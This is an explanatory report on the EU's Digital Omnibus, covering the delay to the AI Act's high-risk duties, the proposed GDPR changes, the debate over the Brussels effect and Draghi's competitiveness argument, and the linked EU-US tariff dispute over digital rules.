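# The EU Digital Omnibus and the debate over the end of the Brussels effect

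## The Brussels effect, the Draghi report and what the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's laws on data protection, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). The package would postpone the strictest parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act and loosen the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

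Many commentators read the proposal as the end of an era. For years, companies in California and governments in Latin America and Asia had adjusted to digital rules that the EU wrote for itself. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia Law School, named this power the Brussels effect. It rested partly on the EU's readiness to regulate more strictly than anyone else, which the Commission now seemed to be giving up. Bradford was more careful, saying that whether one calls the package simplification or deregulation, the EU is "certainly moving away from the high water mark of regulation" (quoted in MacCarthy and Propp, 2025, *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*). This leaves open how far the EU has gone and whether anyone outside Europe will behave differently as a result.

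### How EU rules spread

Bradford set out the theory in a 2012 article and extended it in a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. The term means the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without treaties or coercion. A foreign company has to follow EU rules when it serves European customers. Bradford argues that it may also follow them elsewhere, because one product and one set of procedures are often cheaper than several. When companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect.

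The de jure Brussels effect occurs when governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU ones. It often follows from the de facto effect. A company that already meets EU rules everywhere loses little if its home government copies them, and it benefits because rivals that sell only at home must then bear the same costs. It therefore has a reason to lobby for similar rules at home, even if it once complained about the EU's.

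Bradford gives five conditions for all this to happen:

- A large market. The EU has about 450 million consumers, most of them well off by world standards, so for most global companies leaving would cost more than complying.
- Regulatory capacity. Officials need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who break them. Under the GDPR, national authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.
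- Strict rules. A company that wants a single standard picks the strictest one it faces, since that one usually satisfies the others. A lax EU rule has no pull.
- Targets that cannot move away. Investors can take their capital to a friendlier jurisdiction, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company that offers them a service has its headquarters.
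- Products that are costly to split by region. If a company can cheaply run one version for Europe and another for everyone else, the EU rule stops at the border.

The GDPR, the usual example, shows the effect both working and failing. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the law's core rights to its consumers around the world, and in August Brazil passed a similar data protection law. But that same spring Facebook rewrote its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. Because the two companies responded to the same law in opposite ways, the last condition seems to be the fragile one. It depends on a company's engineering and cost calculations, and very little on what the EU does.

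The Digital Omnibus bears most directly on strictness and less visibly on capacity. One official reason for delaying parts of the AI Act was that the EU and its member states had not set up the systems needed to apply them in time.

### From the Draghi report to the package

The push to cut rules came largely from inside the EU. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to report on the EU's competitiveness. The Draghi report appeared in September 2024 and named heavy regulation among the reasons Europe lags in technology. The Commission had already promised in March 2023 to cut companies' reporting duties by 25%. In January 2025 it expanded that promise in a programme called the Competitiveness Compass, which aimed to reduce administrative burdens by at least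 25% for all companies, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones, before the Commission's term ends in 2029.

A series of omnibus bills followed in different policy fields, and the digital one was the seventh. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is projected to save €5 billion by 2029. On the day it proposed the digital omnibus, the Commission also opened the Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of the combined effect of EU digital laws on companies that must obey all of them. The Commission therefore did not intend the omnibus to be its final review of these laws, and the Fitness Check could lead to further proposals or to none.

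The package left out two of the best-known digital laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of large online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how they handle content. MacCarthy and Propp point out that these were the laws the Trump administration was most likely to attack. In the week of the proposal, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the DMA's heaviest duties, and on 5 December it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. MacCarthy and Propp infer that worry about European companies drove the omnibus more than American pressure did, which is a reasonable inference, though it rests on timing.

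### The AI omnibus

The package had two halves, and they have had very different fates. The AI omnibus, which amends the AI Act, is now law.

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices outright and places the heaviest duties for permitted AI on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes the act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers of either kind have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that they comply before they sell. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products.

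Companies normally show that they comply with a law by following harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the law's general requirements into things an engineer can test. The standards for the AI Act were late, so the Commission proposed that the duties start only after the standards or equivalent guidance were ready, six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for regulated products. If the standards never arrived, the duties would still apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

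The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in March 2026, as summarised in CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

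The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) no longer ties the deadlines to the standards and instead fixes them at the latest dates the Commission's version allowed. Its preamble justifies the postponement by citing the late standards and member states' delay in setting up supervisory authorities. Fixed dates are also easier to plan for, because under the Commission's version a company could not have known its exact deadline until the standards came out.

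| Rule | AI Act (2024) | Proposal (November 2025) | Final law (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems: listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after standards are ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems: regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
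| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | none | none | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models, new | 2 August 2025 | no change | no change |
| General-purpose AI models on sale before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | no change | no change |

MacCarthy and Propp stress that the delay leaves the duties themselves unchanged. Their wording is the same, but the later date can increase the number of systems exempt from them. Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The European Union regulation now specifies that if a company has lawfully sold one unit before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt. The extra sixteen months for listed uses therefore give companies more time to bring out systems that may never have to meet the duties. The exception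 is systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. How much the exemption matters depends on how often companies significantly change their products' designs, and AI products change often.

On several other points Parliament and the Council pulled the Commission's text back towards the original act.

The Digital Omnibus also changed the registration rules. Under the 2024 AI Act, a company can avoid the high-risk duties if it decides that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system falls under a listed use. The act required the company to enter any such system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish the entry and keep only an internal assessment, which would have left outsiders with no way of knowing who had claimed the exemption. The final law keeps the entry, but companies no longer have to summarise their grounds for the claim or list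 the countries where they sell the system.

The lawmakers also weakened the act's rule on AI literacy less than the Commission had proposed. The original act obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission wanted to remove this obligation and instead have itself and the member states encourage AI literacy. The final text still requires companies to "take measures to support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Commission also wanted to let more companies use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where necessary to find and correct bias in their systems. The lawmakers agreed to include more companies but kept the act's original requirement that such use be strictly necessary.

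They loosened the rules more for machinery. Industrial machines with AI safety components move from the AI Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so faithfully, manufacturers will follow one rulebook instead of two, and protection will stay about the same. Makers of other regulated products may also get some relief, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that duplicate duties can be removed.

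Other parts of the law make the AI Act stricter, or at least easier to enforce. The AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers. The Commission had proposed this. The final text extends it to companies within the same group, excludes areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and specifies the powers. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and they can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The companies concerned are mostly American, so these provisions are unexpected in a law that people describe as a retreat.

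The Omnibus also added a ban on nudifier apps that was not in the Commission's proposal. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the ninth prohibited practice, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban forbids the sale of AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

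The AI omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots, though commentators contradict each other on this. Part of the confusion may come from loose descriptions of the act. MacCarthy and Propp, for instance, mention "general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots" alongside high-risk uses, and a reader could easily conclude that the delay covers both. But general-purpose AI models have their own chapter, with duties on documentation and copyright and, for the most powerful models, on assessing and reducing serious risks. Article 113(b) brought this chapter into force on 2 August 2025, and the European Union's amendments replace the points on either side of that provision but do not change it. Article 111(3), which gives older models until August 2027 to comply, is also unchanged. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these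 models began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

The Omnibus did change a detail about codes of practice, the voluntary documents that developers can follow to show that they meet these duties. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by a formal legal act. It publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and developers may rely on a code that passes. The lack of a delay to these duties matters a good deal for the Brussels effect, because they fall on the largest American and Chinese AI developers.

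### The data omnibus

The other half of the package, the data omnibus, is still a proposal. It would amend the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and cyber incident reporting.

Its most disputed clause concerned what counts as personal data. The Commission wanted this to depend on who holds the data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a laboratory without the key. The GDPR would not apply to the laboratory if it had no reasonable means of identifying the patients, even if a later recipient could. MacCarthy and Propp call this "hardly groundbreaking", because the EU's Court of Justice had recently ruled much the same way. Europe's data protection authorities disagreed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change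 "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The definition matters because none of the GDPR's protections apply to data that falls outside it.

The most important clause for AI concerns "legitimate interest". The GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking if it has a sound reason that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. Those people can object. The Commission proposed to state in the law that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, many developers already do so, but the legal grounds are contested, so the change would mostly settle the dispute in their favour. The proposal would also make it easier to use sensitive data in AI and let commercial research count as scientific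 research. MacCarthy and Propp see this as a break with tradition, since the EU had long prided itself on a data protection law that favours no particular technology.

The member states began to trim the proposal early, opposing its new definition of personal data from February 2026. In March the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first compromise by the Council of the EU, which removed several of the changes EDRi thought most dangerous. But EDRi still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole bill (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council settled its position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

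That position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, on which the board of national data protection authorities would give guidance. It retains legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, in a new article of the GDPR. The governments rejected the one cookie proposal that privacy groups had liked, a browser setting that would tell every website whether a user accepts tracking. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany and France had opposed it out of concern for European businesses. The Council would instead lengthen the list of cookies that need no consent, and stop websites from asking again for four months after a user has answered. It also rejected a single EU portal for reporting cyber incidents in favour of national ones, which would simplify reporting less than the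 Commission had proposed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the changes' effects.

Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookie rules alone, according to *Ranking* by noyb, a privacy group that opposes much of the proposal. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart, and later that month Rudl gave February 2027 as the expected date for a position. That date may slip, because a dispute inside the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, has halted the talks there, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For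 now, companies face the same GDPR as before the Commission's proposal.

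## The case for cutting back EU digital rules

The economic case for the Digital Omnibus comes mostly from Mario Draghi, who is more concerned with the EU's growth than with its influence abroad. In his view, Europe has fallen so far behind the United States that it will soon be unable to pay for its welfare states, defence and climate policy together. On this view, the EU should cut back its digital rules if they contribute to the gap, even if other countries admire them.

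### Draghi's argument

Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), begins with the EU's labour productivity, which rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. This shortfall accounts for about 70% of the gap in GDP per person between the EU and the US.

Draghi attributes the reversal mainly to digital technology. Europe produced few large internet companies, and its other companies were slow to adopt the technology the internet made possible. His report calculates that, outside the main digital industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019. The difference almost disappears when the remaining member states are included. This calculation may understate the role of technology, because American banks and professional firms also used it to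 become more productive.

The argument against regulation is that it makes it harder for young companies to grow. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws that focus on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. A company that expands from one member state to another has to deal with new authorities, and often with requirements that the national government has added to the EU minimum, a practice known as gold-plating. Even the GDPR, a single text for the whole EU, works differently from country to country. The laws also overlap. The employers' federation BusinessEurope examined 13 of them and found duplication across 169 requirements, with inconsistencies in 11%.

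Small firms suffer most, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. In the report's foreword, Draghi writes that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. He concludes that often only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply. If so, laws meant partly to restrain American technology companies may protect them from European competitors. Some of those competitors also move abroad. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters out of Europe, nearly all to the US.

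Draghi also objects that many EU laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent harms that might never occur. His example is the AI Act, which places extra requirements on general-purpose AI models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Some models had already passed that threshold when he wrote.

A year later, Draghi (2025) was more specific. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, the text of a speech he gave on 16 September, he called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR and said that legal uncertainty over the use of public web data was delaying AI in Europe. He thought the AI Act's first bans had caused no major complications and that the code of practice for general-purpose AI models had clarified companies' responsibilities. But he wanted the EU to pause the rules for high-risk AI systems "until we better understand the drawbacks", and more generally to judge AI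 by its demonstrated risks after release. Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported on the day of the speech that businesses had been asking the EU to "stop the clock" for some time.

The AI omnibus postpones the high-risk duties, as Draghi wanted, but it does so because the standards and the supervisory authorities were late. He wanted a pause to find out whether the duties do more harm than good, and the omnibus does not make the end of the delay depend on that. It also does not adopt his preference for checking systems after release, which would have been a much larger change. Under that approach, a company could sell a flawed system for screening job applicants, and the authorities would act only after it had rejected people unfairly.

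### Critics who want deeper cuts

For some critics, this is why the omnibus is a disappointment. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post from autumn 2025, predicted that Brussels would not undo the act because of the incentives of the people who would have to do it. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' income, so ambitious officials have little money to spend and write laws instead. Members of the European Parliament are willing to pass them because legislating is their job. Afterwards, the people best placed to repeal the law are those who spent years negotiating it, and they would have to admit a mistake. Gabriele Mazzini, the act's principal drafter at the Commission, has admitted one. He says that lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose AI models in a rush after ChatGPT appeared, and he now wants the EU to stop the act or change it substantially.

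The post also gives an example of what Europe might lose. An American entrepreneur building software that tailors lessons to each child told Silicon Continent that he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. According to the post, the AI Act bans only one feature, software that infers pupils' emotions, and the rest of the product would be legal but subject to the high-risk duties. If he stayed out because he thought the whole product would be banned, the law's complexity deters companies in addition to the duties it imposes.

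The prediction was half right. Within about two months the Commission proposed reopening both the AI Act and the GDPR, a step not predicted in the post. But lawmakers kept nearly all of the high-risk duties.

Nestoras and Mantas (2025) reached a similar view in *EU Digital Omnibus: Simpler Rules, Same Regulatory Weight*, written for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, two weeks before the Commission published its proposal. They expected companies to file fewer duplicate reports but have the same obligations, because the Commission was asking how to administer its rules more smoothly, not whether each rule was worth its cost. They recommended that the EU review laws such as the AI Act every three to five years to decide whether they are still necessary. EPICENTER's own panel of 22 experts was somewhat more positive, giving the plan an average of 6.55 on a scale where 0 is complete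 regulation, 5 is no change and 10 is complete deregulation.

The Commission's proposal went further than Nestoras and Mantas had predicted. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data and ended companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. Parliament and the Council then reversed or softened several of these changes, so the forecast was closer to the final AI law than to the proposal.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), written after the AI omnibus became law, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels has only given itself more time.

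All three believe that a delay changes neither the duties nor the uncertainty. They are largely right about the duties, apart from the wider exemption for systems already on the market.

The omnibus's effect on uncertainty is harder to judge. Companies now know when they must comply, but they cannot be sure what compliance will involve until the standards are ready. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), written for the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, the economist Bertin Martens thinks the omnibus may make this worse. The Commission had already planned about two dozen implementing acts and guidelines, and it then promised more guidance. These documents take years to write, and Martens expects many to be out of date by the time they are approved. He also expected the omnibus to take at least a year to pass. The AI half took eight months, but his concern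 about the guidance still applies.

### The dispute over causes

The main reply to Draghi and to these critics is that they have the wrong culprit, or at least a minor one. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. But she denies that strict digital rules are the reason, and offers four other explanations:

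- The EU's digital market is still fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country cannot easily expand to the rest.
- Capital markets are underdeveloped, and growing companies run short of money.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, which discourages people from taking risks.
- The EU has no active immigration policy to attract foreign talent, on which American technology companies have relied heavily.

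If Bradford is right, repealing the AI Act might not help Europe produce a company like Google, and Europe could fix these four problems while keeping its rules.

The timing seems to support Bradford. Draghi's own figures show Europe starting to fall behind in the mid-1990s, while the GDPR has applied only since 2018 and the AI Act dates from 2024. But this is not conclusive, because the GDPR replaced a 1995 data protection directive. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whose work Bradford disputes, argues that strict privacy rules were already holding back European internet start-ups in those years, while American start-ups had weak privacy duties and little liability for what users posted.

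Draghi and Bradford disagree over how much regulation matters, but both blame the fragmented market and the shortage of capital. Draghi notes that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the US, and he wants common insolvency rules and better offers for leading foreign researchers. Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024) likewise lists high compliance costs as one of several factors, alongside poor use of data and too little private investment in start-ups.

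The effects of fragmentation and regulation are hard to separate, because some of the fragmentation is in the regulation itself. Martens says that several advanced AI models were held back in Europe for nearly a year because the EU's 27 national data protection authorities interpreted the GDPR differently on AI training. He sees the problem as uncertainty over which interpretation would prevail, rather than compliance costs. The delay could support either Draghi's argument or Bradford's, but the remedy is the same, a single interpretation for the whole EU, whether strict or lenient. Much of what Draghi complains about could therefore be fixed without lowering the level of protection, and so without giving up the strictness on which the Brussels effect depends.

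Fragmented markets and thin capital are also harder to fix. Draghi said in his speech that regulation is where the EU "can act fastest and most decisively", while other reforms need new powers, money or the agreement of national governments. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from the regulation research centre CERRE, found that progress on his recommendations had been slow. The EU may have started with its digital rules because they were the easiest to change, so its choice is weak evidence of how much damage they were doing.

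### What the package could add

The Commission expects modest savings from the digital omnibus, up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Draghi wants Europe to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Particle.news' *Draghi Urges EU to Accelerate Reforms and Pause Parts of AI Law* puts this at 4.4–4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP, which implies an economy of about €17 trillion. The projected savings, spread over several years, equal about 0.03% of one year's output and would pay for a little over two days of the investment Draghi wants.

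Supporters could fairly answer that saved paperwork is the wrong measure of the omnibus's benefits. If clearer rules persuade companies to build or sell products in Europe that they would otherwise have kept out, the gain could be much larger, and a count of administrative costs would not include it. But that depends on the omnibus making the rules clearer, which Martens doubts. The estimate of administrative savings also predates the lawmakers' changes, and the Draghi report notes that neither Parliament nor the Council has a method for measuring the effect of its own amendments. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a note from Parliament's research service dated the day after the Commission's proposal, warned that simplification might not be enough to boost innovation.

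Martens expects the largest gains from the clause that lets companies train AI on publicly available personal data under the GDPR's "legitimate interest" basis. It would benefit developers directly, and might also benefit speakers of Europe's smaller languages, for which there is little other text to train on. The Council has kept this clause but rejected another idea he liked, a browser setting that would have spared people from cookie banners. Martens had already criticised the Commission's exemption for media websites, which would have let them keep collecting data for advertising. He also complains that the package leaves manufacturers in control of the data their connected devices produce, so customers who have paid for a machine may have to pay again to share its data with another company.

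### How much weight regulation carries

Much of the evidence cited for the burden of EU rules is weak. The survey of small firms covers all regulation, including national rules that no digital omnibus could change, and companies have an interest in complaining. Draghi compares the number of laws passed between 2019 and 2024, when the EU passed around 13,000 acts and the US enacted about 3,500 pieces of federal legislation and passed 2,000 resolutions. This comparison leaves out US state laws and measures the volume of legislation, not its cost. The report concedes that the EU has no common method for assessing the burden.

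Draghi and Silicon Continent also mention that American companies produced 40 large AI models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The AI Act can hardly have caused this gap, because it entered into force only in August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose AI models began a year later.

Draghi's most precise claim is that the GDPR makes data about 20% more expensive for European companies than for their American rivals. He attributes this figure to "research" but names no study. Even if it is correct, a company's total costs would rise by much less than 20%, because data is only one of its inputs.

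The best evidence comes from economic studies of what happened after the GDPR took effect. Martens cites a 2023 review of these studies by the economist Garrett Johnson and reports that the law reduced investment in digital services in the EU, raised prices for consumers and concentrated user data in the largest technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. The last finding supports Draghi's view that complex rules favour big firms. Together, the findings make it hard to hold that strict regulation is harmless. But they concern only one law and do not show how much of the gap with the US it explains. They also leave out the benefits of greater privacy, and Martens himself says that economists urgently need to understand the trade-off better.

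There is no comparable evidence on the AI Act's high-risk duties, because no company has yet had to meet them. Draghi wanted to pause them until the EU better understood their drawbacks, but economists cannot measure most of those drawbacks until the duties apply.

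## The case that the retreat weakens Europe

Some opponents of the Digital Omnibus think it takes legal protection away from Europeans. Others worry that foreign governments and companies will stop trusting EU laws to last, or that the EU has weakened its bargaining position in its trade dispute with the United States.

### Rights

MacCarthy and Propp quote Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist known for court cases against sending personal data to America, who called the package "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". Before the package was published, the Social Democrats, Greens and liberals in the European Parliament protested against the drafts in letters that William Echikson quotes in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The Greens asked the Commission to "reverse course and focus on actual simplification", the liberals found some of the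 changes "extremely worrying", and the Social Democrats warned of deregulation. Echikson himself thinks Europe will eventually have to deregulate.

The groups object partly to the word "simplification". Nobody loses protection if a company files one report instead of two and the authorities still get the same information. But the Commission also wanted to abolish the public register entry for companies that exempt themselves from the high-risk duties, and to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Those changes would save companies work by taking information or rights away from other people.

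Lawmakers accepted much of this criticism. The final AI law keeps the register entry, and the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition, so Schrems's remark describes the proposal better than anything the EU has adopted. The main clause still in dispute covers training AI under "legitimate interest". *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports a wider concern that the package gives companies too much discretion in interpreting their duties. Legitimate interest is a good example, because the company itself first judges whether its reasons outweigh people's rights.

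Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, answered critics by saying he had "no immediate plans" to change it further. That is a weak assurance while the Commission's wider review of digital laws is still open.

### Credibility

Bradford is more worried about how the changes look to others. While the omnibus was still a proposal, she said in an interview with the technology consultancy Sogeti that revisiting the AI Act so soon "risks eroding credibility" and creates uncertainty just as companies are adjusting. She also feared it would send mixed signals to the many governments drafting their own AI laws and looking to Europe for direction.

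Companies that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline spent money that their slower rivals saved, so they now have a reason to wait when the next EU deadline approaches. A government that models its law on the EU's takes a similar risk, since it may end up with stricter rules than the EU.

But in the same interview Bradford asks for rules now and "a willingness to revise them as the technology evolves", so she cannot be objecting to revision alone. Her argument is stronger as an objection to the timing, because the EU changed the high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them and so had learned nothing from practice. However, the technical standards were late, and enforcing the rules before companies had an agreed way to test their compliance would also have damaged the EU's reputation.

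*Brussels power, not Brussels overreach*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, ties the EU's credibility to well-designed rules and consistent enforcement. It describes the Brussels effect as a magnet that works when EU rules are "coherent, predictable and proportionate", and recommends simplifying them while enforcing the DMA and DSA firmly. The paper argues that companies and foreign governments will test a law's limits at first, but that steady, court-supervised enforcement gradually settles it. It also warns against overreach, citing the EU's corporate sustainability law, under which a foreign group with one modest European subsidiary could have duties covering its operations worldwide.

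On this view, a shorter rulebook could make the EU more credible if the Commission and national authorities enforce it. The ECFR commentary agrees that weak enforcement is the larger problem. It blames Ireland, where the big American companies have their European headquarters, for stalling GDPR cases, and describes national enforcement of the DSA as slow and inconsistent. The omnibus does little to fix either problem.

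### Bargaining power

The ECFR commentary's main argument is that the omnibus makes the EU easier to coerce. By suggesting that Europe lags because it regulates too much, the Commission accepts the main US accusation against EU laws and makes the laws it wants to keep harder to defend. The Trump administration then pushes for more concessions, because it does not regard a partial one as "an invitation to negotiate".

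The commentary's evidence is a meeting in Brussels on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission published the package. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met EU trade ministers. The EU wanted relief from the 50% tariff that the US had charged on European steel and aluminium since June. A trade deal in July had set a 15% tariff on most EU goods but left the metals out.

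Lutnick linked the tariff to digital rules, above all the DMA and DSA. He offered "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange for rolling them back (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). He was milder with reporters in Brussels, asking the EU only to apply the rules in a "more balanced" way, not to repeal them (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, called the offer blackmail. She said the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

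This exchange is weaker evidence than the commentary suggests. The omnibus did not touch the DMA or DSA, so Lutnick was asking for something the Commission had not offered. The package failed to satisfy the Americans, but their demand predated it. *The New Containment Doctrine*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that Greer's office had listed both laws as trade barriers in March 2025, and that Trump had threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules that August.

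A better test came in December 2025, when Greer's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP, the logistics group DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies the office named.

By April 2026 the Commission had softened its line. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had agreed to open a "digital dialogue" with Washington, and *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that the EU had begun to stress cooperation more than fines. Šefčovič ruled out concessions on the laws themselves but said the EU was "ready to talk". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (ITIF, 2026) quotes Greer as saying that month that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really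 for the first time ever". In June the EU adopted the laws needed to carry out its side of the July 2025 trade deal, according to *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (EUbusiness, 2026).

None of this lowered the 50% tariff. The US did reduce its rates on some products made from the metals, such as farm equipment, but it did so as part of general revisions to its metal tariffs rather than in a bargain over digital rules. Axel Eggert of the European steel association Eurofer said the April revision would "in reality change little", according to Business Recorder.

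The Commission then became stricter again. On 23 July it fined Google €890 million under the DMA (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store. Google was the third company fined under the act, after Apple and Meta.

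American pressure may have affected the timing. PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess* cites the German newspaper Handelsblatt's sources, who said the decision had been delayed for months amid internal disagreement and pressure from Washington. The Commission also left room for a settlement. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission praised Google's proposed search changes as "substantial progress towards compliance".

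Trump responded the next day by saying that the US would investigate EU trade practices, that the fines on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff to follow (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The investigation would come under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets the president impose tariffs on countries that discriminate against American business.

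In October the US repeated that it would not lower its steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quotes. On 1 December Euronews' *États-Unis : Washington veut surtaxer de 15 % les produits de l’UE* (2026) reported that the steel tariff was still up to 50%.

So the EU got no relief on the metals themselves, whether the Commission was conciliatory or strict. This supports the claim that concessions gain the EU nothing. There is less evidence that they invite further demands. In October 2026 the US wanted much the same thing as in November 2025, and Trump's July threat followed a fine, not a concession. The EU has also never accepted the trade Lutnick offered, so nobody knows whether weaker enforcement of the DMA would have lowered the tariff. The closest it came to a concession on the DMA was delaying the Google decision,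 if American pressure caused the delay, and that brought no relief either.

The US also has reasons for tariffs that are unrelated to digital rules. The 15% tariff on EU goods in the Euronews headline is part of a proposal covering 14 economies. The US justifies the proposal by accusing those economies of excess factory capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*), and changing the DMA would not address that accusation.

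### "Washington Pull" and containment

Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, also writing for CEPA, see the omnibus as part of a larger EU shift towards the more permissive American approach to technology, driven by Europe's need to innovate and a "Washington Pull". They say that US pressure had escalated from criticism to explicit trade threats by the time they wrote, and that the omnibus would give American AI developers access to a large store of Europeans' data. They do not say whether the need to innovate or the pull from Washington is stronger, but they expect the EU's response to further pressure to show it.

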